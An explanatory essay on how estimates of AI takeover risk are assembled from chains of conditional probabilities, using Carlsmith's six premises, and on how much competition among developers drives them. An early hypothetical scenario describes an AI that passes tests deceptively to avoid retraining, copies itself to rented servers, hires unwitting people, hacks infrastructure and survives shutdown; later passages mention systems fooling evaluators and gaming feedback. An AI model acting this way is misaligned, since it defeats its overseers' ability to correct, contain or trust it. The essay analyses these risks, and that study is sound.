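# Competitive pressure inside estimates of AI takeover risk

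## How a takeover probability is built

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain power over humanity that humans cannot take back. Researchers who worry about it mostly have in mind systems with aims their makers did not intend, a case they call misaligned takeover. Several have published probabilities for it, usually by a stated date. Forecasters produce many of these numbers by splitting the event into steps, judging how likely each step is, and multiplying the results. Some steps concern the technology, such as what AI systems will be able to do and how hard it will be to control their aims. Others concern companies and governments, particularly whether they will deploy a dangerous system for fear that a rival will do so first.

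### Alignment, deployment and takeover

An AI system is aligned when it behaves as its designers intend, but many failures have nothing to do with alignment. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price had the right objective but pursued it badly. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and ordinary failure to an employee giving a bad presentation.

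Wrong objectives can arise because developers train modern AI systems, repeatedly adjusting them towards outputs that score well, rather than writing them line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. First, the score may be a poor measure of what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

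This kind of fault is harmless in a coin-collecting agent but worrying in a much more capable system. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that makes plans and understands its situation may have a reason to acquire money, computers or influence.

Deployment is the point at which a system moves from development and testing into a position of real influence. Carlsmith uses roughly this definition and concedes that the move is often gradual, with each of several decisions giving the system a little more to do. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* more narrowly ties deployment to making a system available to users. The wider definition suits the subject better because a company can hand its own research or computer security to a system that no customer has used, and a misaligned system in that position already has influence.

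In one possible takeover, a company trains an AI system to run its research division and rewards it for measured results. Training leaves the system with an aim slightly different from the intended one, which is to score high on those measures by any means. It behaves well in every test because the company would retrain a system it caught cheating. The company then deploys it with a budget and access to servers. Over several months, the system copies itself onto rented computers elsewhere, earns money through online businesses and hires people who do not know whom they are working for. It breaks into the networks of firms that run automated factories and power grids. When staff notice and switch off the original, the copies keep running, and they control so much infrastructure that no government can shut them down without wrecking the systems its own population depends on.

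Every element of that story is on Carlsmith's list of ways a system might gain power, and he adds that each can fail. Large operations are hard to hide, and the defenders will also have advanced technology, perhaps including AI systems that work as intended. A takeover might instead involve many systems, and they might gain much of their power peacefully, by selling things people want to buy.

"Loss of control" is a broader term than misaligned takeover, which requires AI systems with unintended aims to end up holding power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A footnote sets aside a passive version, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any system working against it. *Reframing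 AI Loss of Control* (2026) broadens the term further and argues that humans could lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI gaining control.

### Credence and conditional probability

There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency, so the published numbers are credences, or degrees of belief that a particular person holds in a claim, written as percentages. Someone with a 5% credence in takeover thinks it about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of twenty. Carlsmith asks readers to hold his figures "very lightly". He gives them anyway because a phrase such as "significant risk" can mean almost anything, and two people who use it may not notice that they disagree.

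A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The chance that a given flight lands late may be 20%; given that it took off two hours late, the chance is far higher. The usual notation is P(B | A), read as "the probability of B given A". To find the probability that two things both happen, one multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first. A third claim extends the chain in the same way:

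P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Here is a chain with invented numbers.

1. By 2050, developers will be able to build AI systems capable of taking power from humanity: 50%.
2. Given 1, at least one developer will deploy such a system while it is misaligned: 40%.
3. Given 1 and 2, misaligned systems will take power and humans will be unable to take it back: 25%.

Picture a thousand possible futures. The systems become possible in 500 of them. In 200 of those 500 somebody deploys a misaligned one, and in 50 of those 200 it ends in takeover. Fifty in a thousand is 5%, which is also 50% × 40% × 25%. The result moves with every premise:

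| Change to the chain | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% × 40% × 25% | 5% |
| Premise 2 falls to 10% | 50% × 10% × 25% | 1.25% |
| Premise 2 rises to 80% | 50% × 80% × 25% | 10% |
| Premise 1 is taken as certain | 100% × 40% × 25% | 10% |
| Every premise is 20 points lower | 30% × 20% × 5% | 0.3% |
| Every premise is 20 points higher | 70% × 60% × 45% | about 19% |

Cutting the probability of any premise to a quarter cuts the result to a quarter. Disagreements about the premises also compound. The forecasters in the last two rows are 40 points apart on each premise, and their conclusions differ by a factor of more than sixty. The same thing happens in real estimates. When Carlsmith used low-end and then high-end values for his own premises, his estimate went from about 1% to about 40%.

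The fourth row matters when comparing published figures. Someone who accepts this chain can say both "5% by 2050" and "10% if the systems get built", because the two statements express the same opinion. If a headline drops the condition, the estimates seem to conflict.

The most common mistake in multiplying the probabilities is to forget that each one should assume the earlier premises are true. In the invented chain, the overall chance that someone deploys a misaligned system of this kind by 2050 is 20%, and the overall chance of takeover is 5%. A forecaster who multiplies 50%, 20% and 5% gets 0.5%, a tenth of the right answer, because this counts the doubt about the first premise three times. Carlsmith describes a subtler form of this mistake, in which people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. If a developer has already deployed a misaligned system capable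 of taking power, then testing or oversight has failed badly, and a judgement about the third premise ought to start from that failure.

The number of premises can also distort the estimate. People hesitate to put 99% on anything, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to about 35%. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting his six-premise argument with three premises, and got about 5% both times. He gave the check little weight because he was used to thinking in six steps. Using fewer premises can also mislead, because it can hide how many separate things must happen for the conclusion to come true.

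Finally, a chain describes only one route to takeover. A misaligned system might break out of a test environment without anyone deciding to deploy it, and the second premise above doesn't cover that case. If the numbers in the chain are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of takeover.

### Where takeover sits among AI risks

Writers on AI risk often sort the dangers by cause. Most build on *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which observed that the field divided risks into accidents and misuse, and proposed adding a structural perspective. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, for instance to fake a politician's voice. A structural risk is, roughly, harm that arises because of the incentives and surroundings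 in which people build and use the technology. The term is loose, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* set out to make it more precise.

Risk taxonomies usually class takeover as a kind of accident or give it its own category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places loss of control among malfunctions, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list misalignment separately from mistakes because a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, while a mistaken one does not realise what it is doing. They also list structural risks, but leave them out of the paper's scope because an AI developer can do much less about them.

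Shah and colleagues group dangers by the remedy they call for, so a hostile user falls under one heading and a misaligned AI system under another. They also warn that the groups overlap and that real scenarios will often involve more than one. The label "misalignment" indicates what sort of engineering might help, but not how much the probability of takeover depends on the developer's incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar complaint about the labels "accident" and "misuse", which in their view direct attention to the last step before the harm. In a takeover, that step is a machine seizing power, which happens only after people have decided to deploy it.

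### Machines or institutions

The second premise of the invented chain combines two claims, that the system is misaligned and that somebody deploys it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates them in its three conditions for loss of control: AI systems have the necessary capabilities, they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and humans deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. According to the report, experts who disagree about the danger disagree about all three conditions.

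Suppose the forecaster explains the 40% as follows. A developer without rivals would keep testing until it was fairly sure of its system, and would have a 10% chance of deploying a misaligned one. The other 30 points come from a race in which several developers cut their testing short because each expects another to release first. Without the race, the chain gives 1.25% instead of 5%, although the machines' capabilities and the difficulty of aligning them are the same in both calculations. If the forecaster instead thinks that no developer would deploy a misaligned system without a race, removing the race lowers the estimate from 5% to zero.

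The supposition is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that economic incentives, strategic pressure and the expectation of a lasting advantage from early adoption shape deployment decisions, and that deployers may face pressure to spend less on safeguards. Carlsmith, introducing a later series of essays, includes the incentive to move faster than someone else in his statement of the alignment problem. If one premise is true only because developers race, does the resulting probability measure a risk from AI systems themselves or from the institutions that develop them?

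On one reading, competition is one of several causes reflected in the estimate. A race to release well-aligned systems might produce shoddy products and bankrupt firms, but it would not produce a misaligned takeover, which requires machines with the wrong aims and the ability to act on them. On this reading, the 5% is an estimate of misaligned takeover based on a realistic assumption about how developers behave, just as a forecast of road deaths is based partly on how fast people drive.

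The other reading is that the number is mainly a forecast of competition. The difference between 1.25% and 5% is then a prediction about whether companies and states will restrain themselves and one another. Someone who quotes the 5% as a measure of how dangerous the technology is also passes on, perhaps without noticing, a view about markets and international politics.

Which of these readings a forecaster accepts affects what evidence should change their estimate. A forecaster who accepts the second should revise it mostly in response to news about treaties, regulation and company conduct. One who accepts the first should pay at least as much attention to research on how AI systems acquire their goals and whether developers can detect the wrong ones before deployment.

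## What makes a risk structural

A forecaster who thinks competition accounts for most of a takeover estimate might call the risk structural. But the word has more than one sense, and a claim that is true in one can be false or meaningless in another.

### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse partly because of the remedies those labels suggest. People who think of an accident look for a more careful or competent engineer, while those who think of misuse try to deter malicious users or keep the technology away from them. Either way, they assume that the harm would have been much less likely if one person or organisation had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations it would have been about as likely anyway, because everyone else is under the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where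 it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

AI can make a catastrophe more likely even if no AI system fails and nobody misuses one. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing them and escalate early in a crisis, making nuclear war more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the railways of 1914 as a possible precedent, because their interlocking timetables pushed European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still dispute how much the railways contributed to the war.

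People's circumstances also shape the AI systems they build and use. This effect matters more for a takeover estimate than the reverse, because it influences which systems developers deploy and how much they test them first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. Work knew that such weapons could go wrong. Legislatures and courts can change such incentives within a country through regulation and liability, but no authority can do the same for rival states.

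### The disabled brake

In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

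The crash was an accident in the sense that nobody wanted it. But treating it as an accident leads investigators to look for a technical fault, and here they would have improved a vision system that had worked. They would also have recommended hiring more careful engineers, which might have helped.

The crash is harder to classify as misuse, though a case can be made. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't require misuse to be malicious, and an engineer who disables a safety device to please his boss has arguably behaved unethically. However, he did not want to hurt anyone. Punishing him might deter others, but the next team would still have the same boss and the same worry about losing their jobs.

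On a structural account, another competent team in the same position would probably have made the same choice. The remedy is then to change that position, for instance with a law against disabling the brake or a chief executive who judges the unit on something other than how smoothly the car drives. Unlike the other accounts, this one needs evidence that most engineers would have given in to the pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe show only that these engineers were under pressure.

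Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone used the same crash in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* to show that the labels overlap. They define structural causes as incentives that make harmful actions more likely, even among competent and well-meaning people. The crash had structural causes by that definition, and they accept that it was also partly an accident.

Clarke and Whittlestone also separate two uses of the word "structural". It can describe a perspective, because one can examine any risk for structural causes, just as one can examine any illness for environmental causes. In this use, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, only how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it. The word can also name a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important. They allow this use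 but warn that the category has vague edges. One of them later commented that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often from a mixture, and that nobody has said what it means for a harm to come "mostly" from one of these.

Other writers have treated structural risk as a category without this caution. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on European Union law, lists structural risks alongside accident and misuse risks as things for organisations to manage, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for structural risks.

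### Krueger's claim

Krueger (2023), a machine-learning researcher, goes much further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, is structural, and compares it to climate change. He adds that a risk can be structural even if an AI system gets out of control. He considers even the stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that misaligned AI will probably kill everyone, "steeped in structural risk", with developers racing each other and teams talking themselves into cutting corners on safety.

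Krueger expects developers to deploy AI recklessly, without accounting for the harm to other people, which he thinks is the default for any unregulated technology that can hurt bystanders. He argues that calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse implies that someone intended the harm. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to it for a large personal benefit.

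Krueger's post includes a slide on how the law grades blame, and a comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post spells out such a scale. It runs from intent, through side effects that a person knew would happen, to recklessness (they knew the effects might happen), negligence (they should have known) and accident (nobody could have expected them to know). Krueger predicts mostly recklessness and negligence, which people with only two labels have to classify as either intent or accident.

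Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the two labels. He asked readers to compare two cases in which an AI kills every human, one where the people who switched it on wanted this and one where they did not. He said newcomers keep assuming he means the first, even after he has denied it many times, so he needs a word for the second. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential technical paper, had used "accident" in roughly this way, for unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when, for example, designers specify the wrong objective. On that definition, a misaligned takeover is an accident no matter how careless the developer was.

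Krueger granted that the simplification had probably been useful in that paper, but he told Byrnes, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also thinks that people who hear about accidents but not incentives will imagine either a machine that wakes up and rebels or an ordinary reliability problem, and will take neither seriously enough.

Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, also thought the classification should depend on whether the developers intended the outcome. If someone builds an AI to make himself dictator but fails to align it, Bensinger counts the resulting disaster as an accident, because the builder's wishes have no effect on a system he cannot control. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it, and suggested replacing "accident" with "unintentional".

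When another commenter proposed "recklessness" instead, Bensinger objected that researchers who do not feel reckless at work would conclude that they were not responsible. He added that arguments about developers' state of mind distract from the properties of the AI.

Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper that lists misalignment and mistakes separately, responded to the complaint about blame by saying that "structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular did wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Byrnes made a similar point about the partial meltdown at the American nuclear plant Three Mile Island, where the official commission had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Krueger called Shah's argument a good point and accepted that it gave a rhetorical reason to avoid "structural". He still thought the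 word often described reality better, because people who hear "accident" tend to conclude that developers just need to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

Byrnes wondered how much of this dispute was about the connotations of a word, and much of it was. An outcome can be unintended, as Bensinger and Byrnes require, and still be due in large part to incentives, as Krueger says. Byrnes eventually accepted that some risks are neither accidents nor misuse, and Krueger clarified that he objected mainly to treating those as the only two options.

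Krueger's "large majority" claim is harder to defend. If "structural" is a perspective, the claim has no clear meaning, for the reason Clarke and Whittlestone gave. If it is a category, the claim means that structural causes are important in most of the scenarios that make up the risk. That is plausible, but Krueger gives no calculation, and it doesn't follow that removing those causes would remove most of the risk. His remark about Yudkowsky has the same gap, because a story that contains a race could end just as badly without one. If alignment is so difficult that even a patient team would fail, the race changes only when a takeover happens.

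### Races and rogue systems

Two longer works try to turn the idea into a framework. One of them, Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, last revised 2025), takes Clarke and Whittlestone's distinction between structural causes and AI's effects on other risks and adds feedback loops. An example of what Kilian calls an antecedent structural cause is a company releasing a misaligned system before testing it properly because a competitor is close behind. An example of an antecedent AI system cause is an AI system helping someone design a biological weapon.

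Causes of both kinds strengthen each other in a feedback loop. Companies speed up deployment to stay ahead of rivals, governments invest public money because they see their national security at stake, and the money intensifies the race between the companies. Kilian traces all of this to trust, power and incentives, which he examines at levels ranging from individuals and firms to states and the whole world.

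The loops add something useful, since a forecaster who treats the intensity of a race as fixed will miss them. But Kilian defines structural risk as covering any dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within society. Very little falls outside that definition, so his statement that most AI risks have structural underpinnings follows almost directly from it. He also cites Clarke and Krueger for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural, although Clarke and Whittlestone had warned against claims about proportions.

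Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), by contrast, appear to separate competition from misalignment in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They list four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AIs (systems that escape human control). They call races an environmental or structural cause and rogue AIs an internal one. They write that controlling AI is a problem inherent in the technology and needs a larger share of technical work than the other three sources.

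They do not maintain this separation throughout their argument. To explain why rogue AIs might seek power, they argue that imperfectly controlled systems will be easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and that companies will find them attractive to deploy, partly because of competition. In a later section, they describe a race that leaves developers less time to learn how to control their systems and ends with the release of one that nobody can control. They think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that companies and states did not agree to end their races.

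The four sources of risk overlap. A takeover by a system that a company released too early would belong under races and also under rogue AIs, so anyone who estimated a probability for each source and added the two would count that takeover twice. Hendrycks and colleagues do not add probabilities this way. They offer the list as a guide to remedies, and overlap does no harm for that purpose.

### Four ingredients

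"Structural" covers too much to show which part of a takeover estimate depends on competition. The cases above contain four more specific ingredients.

- **Demand** is the pull to deploy a system because it is useful. A company feels it even without a rival, since a system that can do the work of a research division is valuable on its own account.
- **An externality** is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Krueger's comparison with climate change rests on this. A power company earns the revenue from burning coal, and most of the damage happens to other people.
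- **Rivalry** is the pull to deploy, or to cut safety work, for fear of being overtaken. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of a superhuman AI if they go ahead, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back. Such leaders may accept a risk of extinction that they would otherwise find unthinkable.
- **Many actors with weak coordination** means that several developers can each deploy a dangerous system and nothing reliably stops all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out, in discussing dangerous biological software, that the least cautious group may then decide the outcome for everyone.

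A simple calculation separates the four. A developer has finished a powerful system and can deploy it now or spend another year testing it, which would remove the danger. It deploys now if

D + q × R > p × L

An AI developer can deploy a system now or wait a year. D is what it gains by not waiting, which measures demand. R is what it would lose if a rival deployed during that year, and q is the probability it assigns to the rival doing so. It assigns probability p to disaster, and L is the part of the damage it takes into account. Any damage to other people that it leaves out of L is an externality. The numbers below are invented, and D, R and L are in billions of dollars.

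| Developer | D | q × R | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 10 | 0 | 5% × 100 = 5 | Deploys |
| Cautious firm, sure its rival will wait | 10 | 0 | 5% × 240 = 12 | Waits |
| Cautious firm, sure its rival will deploy | 10 | 4 | 5% × 240 = 12 | Deploys |
| Reckless newcomer | 10 | 0 | 1% × 100 = 1 | Deploys |

The monopolist has no competitors, but it still deploys because it stands to gain 10 and counts only the loss of the company itself, which is worth 100. If the disaster would cost the world 100,000, roughly a year of global output, a decision-maker who counted everyone's losses would compare a gain of 10 with an expected loss of 5,000 and would wait. Demand and an externality are therefore enough to produce a reckless deployment, though they do not always produce one. A monopolist's customers will mostly still be there next year, so its gain from hurrying may be small,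 and with a D of 4 it would wait. Hendrycks and colleagues propose strict legal liability to make companies count more of the damage, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability alone would not make it count the full 100,000.

The cautious firms count some of the harm to other people, which raises L to 240, and either would wait if it were alone. But each also stands to lose 4 if the other deploys first, so it deploys once q exceeds one half, meaning that it thinks the other is more likely than not to deploy. Both then end up worse off, by their own reckoning, than if both had waited. Rivalry leads these firms to deploy, and the remedy is comparatively easy because they don't have to become more virtuous and need only a reliable way to check that the other is waiting.

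The newcomer thinks the danger is 1% and counts only its own losses. It would deploy even without competitors, so rivalry doesn't explain its decision. An agreement between the cautious firms wouldn't stop it, and once it has deployed, they may no longer have reason to wait. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of being this reckless, the chance that at least one is rises from 5% with one developer to about 10% with two and about 40% with ten.

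The monopolist's decision has a structural cause by Clarke and Whittlestone's definition, because its incentives favour a harmful act. But the monopolist fails Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche test, because a change of mind at that one company would remove the risk. The cautious firms pass the test, because if one held back alone, its rival could still deploy. The newcomer passes only if others like it are waiting to take its place.

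Competition in the ordinary sense includes rivalry and some of the effect of having many actors, but not demand or externalities. Krueger could therefore be right that most of the risk is structural even if races account for only a modest part of it. When a disaster needs several causes at once, dividing responsibility among them requires a further rule.

### Causes and outcomes

So far this section has discussed structural causes, which are features of the situation that make a harm more likely. Some writers also describe outcomes as structural, meaning harms that consist of a changed social order, with no misaligned system seizing power. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the examples of markets becoming monopolies and privacy eroding as data becomes cheaper to collect and sell. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which people hand over one task after another to AI because it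 is convenient, lose the skills to take the tasks back, and end up dependent on AI systems without any violent coup.

A misaligned takeover can have structural causes, but it does not need them. If a company releases a misaligned system early because it fears a rival, and the system takes power, the cause is structural. Structural causes are weak or absent if a patient developer with no rivals deploys a system that has fooled its tests and then takes power. Structural causes can also lead to harms that are neither takeovers nor changes in the social order, such as Byrnes's example of a war in which each side's AI does what its generals want and humanity dies in the crossfire.

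An estimate of takeover risk should include takeovers whatever their causes, and exclude structural outcomes. The difficult cases are gradual ones. Clarke and Whittlestone mention stories in which competent, well-meaning people keep handing control to more advanced systems to stay competitive, until AI systems control the future. The incentives are the same however such a story ends, so its classification depends on how the AI systems behave and what they aim for. It is a structural outcome if the systems keep doing what their operators ask but people can no longer manage without them, and a misaligned takeover if the systems have aims that nobody intended and use their position to keep humans from taking power back. A forecaster who counts both will report a higher number than one who counts only takeovers, even if they agree about what is likely to happen.

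## Where competition enters Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is the best-known estimate that breaks takeover risk into a chain of conditional claims, like the invented one in the first section. He explains each of his six credences briefly and discusses most of them at length in earlier chapters, so a reader can check which ones depend on how companies and states behave.

Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands the world well enough to see what it would gain from having more power. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models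 only the game.

The chain also depends on a distinction between two standards of alignment. A fully aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input, while a practically aligned system only has to avoid this on the inputs it will receive once deployed. A system that would misbehave only when offered control of a weapons factory is practically aligned if it never receives that offer.

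### The six credences

Carlsmith's premises all concern the period up to 2070.

1. Developers will be able to build APS systems at a cost they can afford: 65%.
2. Developers will have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically aligned than to build ones that would be practically misaligned but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy": 40%.
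4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. The sixth premise is about how bad the outcome would be, so the probability of a misaligned takeover is the product of the first five, 5.4%.

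A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* questioned whether the product of the six premises' probabilities could represent the whole risk. In the finished report, Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two for routes the premises leave out, such as researchers building a system out of curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to build it.

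In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not revise the separate credences. The change is hard to interpret because, by his own account, his central estimate had varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. Faster progress in AI probably does not explain the whole increase, since the product of the six premises would be only 7.9% even if premise 1 were certain. He must have raised his credence in at least one later premise, unless he came to expect much more risk from routes outside the chain. He did not say in the note whether he had become more pessimistic about the AI systems or about the people deploying them.

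That is still the latest figure in the report. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced a text less than half as long, for an Oxford University Press essay collection. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad takes his statement of the argument from this shorter text, and the date in it is still 2070. But he restates the premises as unconditional claims, so the credences above do not fit his version. For example, the 40% on premise 5 is conditional on misaligned systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage.

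### His reasons, sorted

In the table below, technical reasons are claims about AI systems and how people can build them. Structural reasons are claims about the situation of the people who build, buy or regulate those systems. Reasons marked "for" support a higher credence, and those marked "against" support a lower one.

| Premise | Credence | Technical reasons | Structural reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
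| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress and expert opinion | None |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | For: planning and awareness help with many tasks and may emerge unasked. Against: specialised systems may do the same work | For: demand for that work |
| 3. Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | For: objectives are hard to control, and systems hard to understand. Against: training and testing may remove many faults | For: externalities, competition, uneven caution. Against: backlash, regulation, liability, danger to the decision-makers themselves |
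| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | For: given premise 3, tempting misaligned systems probably exist. Against: their capabilities and time horizons may be limited | For: many actors, weak international coordination, externalities, pressure to follow the careless. Against: responses to early incidents, market pressure, regulation |
| 5. Power-seeking disempowers humanity | 40% | For: rapid progress, failures that stay hidden. Against: power on that scale is hard to gain | For: careful actors pay an alignment tax. Against: recalls, laws and international agreements |
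| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | None | None |

Most of the entries for premise 5 come from an earlier chapter on how humans might correct a misbehaving system. To explain the 40% itself, Carlsmith says only that a trillion dollars of damage is far from total disempowerment, especially if AI progresses slowly, and that the world might or might not respond effectively by then.

### Demand without a race

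Premise 1 is a forecast about technology. Carlsmith drew partly on an investigation by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which started from the human brain, extrapolated trends in machine learning, and put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65%. Rivalry could bring APS systems sooner by increasing spending on research, but Carlsmith does not give this as a reason for his forecast. The deadline was half a century away, so a few years' difference would not have changed his answer much.

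In premise 2, Carlsmith uses "strong incentives" to mean something broader than companies racing one another, as a footnote shows. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and the only or cheapest way to make one is with flammable wood. Carpenters then have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay just as much, or more, for a fireproof one. Similarly, there can be a strong incentive to build APS systems even if nobody wants a machine that understands the value of power, as long as people want the work done and APS systems are the most efficient way to do it.

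Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect this. The main one is that planning and strategic awareness are useful in themselves, since running a company or a research programme largely means choosing actions for their likely effects. The other two are closer to the table-maker's problem. Training one general planner and adapting it to each task may be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, and planning may also arise unintentionally in any sufficiently sophisticated system.

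His remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that planners of this kind are not needed. He thinks people have often been wrong to assume that a machine must do a task the way humans do. Self-driving cars, for example, can drive with little understanding of their surroundings. Perhaps collections of narrow systems will do most of the valuable work. The premise could still be true in that case, because narrow systems can together form an APS system. He imagines an automated chief executive in which one program proposes plans, another predicts their earnings, a third checks whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they run the company, even though no single program is trying to.

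All of this is demand in the sense of the previous section, so it doesn't require a competitor. Rivalry can add to the demand, and elsewhere in the report Carlsmith expects competitive pressure to lead to increasingly complete automation of long-term work. But he does not mention rivals when he explains the 80%, so someone who thinks the AI race is about to end has little reason to lower it.

### Aligned systems and attractive ones

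Premise 3 joins a claim about engineering, that practical alignment will be hard, to a claim about buyers. Carlsmith expects developers to have trouble controlling objectives, for the reasons described earlier. In one of his examples, a system trained on human feedback to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping it. Developers also understand little of what happens inside the systems they train, and a system capable of strategy might work to pass their tests.

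Carlsmith is unsure how far these problems go. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, and developers can also limit what a system can do or the situations it is used in. Fifty years is also a long time to make progress. He thinks full alignment is very likely to be difficult, but he finds the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge, and this uncertainty is a large part of why his credence is 40% and not higher.

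Premise 3 includes a claim about buyers, because it covers only misaligned systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy". Carlsmith writes that if developers cannot stop cleaning robots from killing cats, there will be a shortage of profitable cleaning robots, not a lot of dead cats. How attractive a system looks depends on both the system and the standards of whoever is choosing. If every developer demanded evidence that only an aligned system could supply, no misaligned system would be attractive, and premise 3 would be false no matter how hard alignment was. In an appendix, Carlsmith slightly lowers his credence in the premise when he stops assuming strong incentives, because fewer misaligned systems would then be tempting enough to deploy.

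The buyer does not have to know what he is buying. Carlsmith adds in parentheses that the premise can hold "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this", meaning that they don't know the system is misaligned. He describes several ways in which a misaligned system could still look attractive:

- The system deceives its testers. He calls this a fairly specific behaviour, because the system has to care about the future enough to want deployment, has to gain from it, and has to escape notice while people are looking for exactly this.
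- The system behaves well in tests without any deception, and the developers overestimate how well they can predict or control it in new situations.
- The developers know or suspect that it is misaligned, and they want to deploy it anyway because of externalities, competition or their own lack of caution.

Only in the last of these does the developer knowingly deploy a misaligned system, and only there does Carlsmith cite competition. A developer with no rivals and no hurry could be fooled in either of the other two ways. Competition could make both more likely, since a developer in a hurry tests less, but ending the race would not reduce the probability of premise 3 to zero.

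Competition also affects the engineering claim, though the explanation of the 40% does not make this obvious. Carlsmith devotes much of his chapter on alignment to ways of making the problem easier. Developers could build systems with short-term objectives, which have less to gain from schemes that take years to succeed. They could also build specialists. A system skilled at one kind of science but bad at hacking and persuasion seems much less dangerous than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. Carlsmith replies that short-term objectives won't suit some of the work people will want machines to do, such as running factories and companies. He also doubts methods that rely on keeping systems weak, because developers will have strong incentives to make their best systems more capable, and a method must keep up "competitively" or become obsolete.

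Premise 3 therefore concerns how hard it is to align whatever systems people insist on building. They insist partly because of demand and partly because of rivalry. If developers agreed to build only modestly capable systems, they would face an easier technical problem with the same tools.

Whether a system is "practically" aligned also depends on the inputs it receives, and people choose many of those. For example, if a system would seek power only when given unsupervised access to a bank's payment network, it is practically aligned at a company that keeps it away from payments. The same system is practically misaligned at a company that connects it to save on staff. A finding that a system is practically misaligned can therefore depend partly on its owner's choices.

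### The trillion-dollar premise

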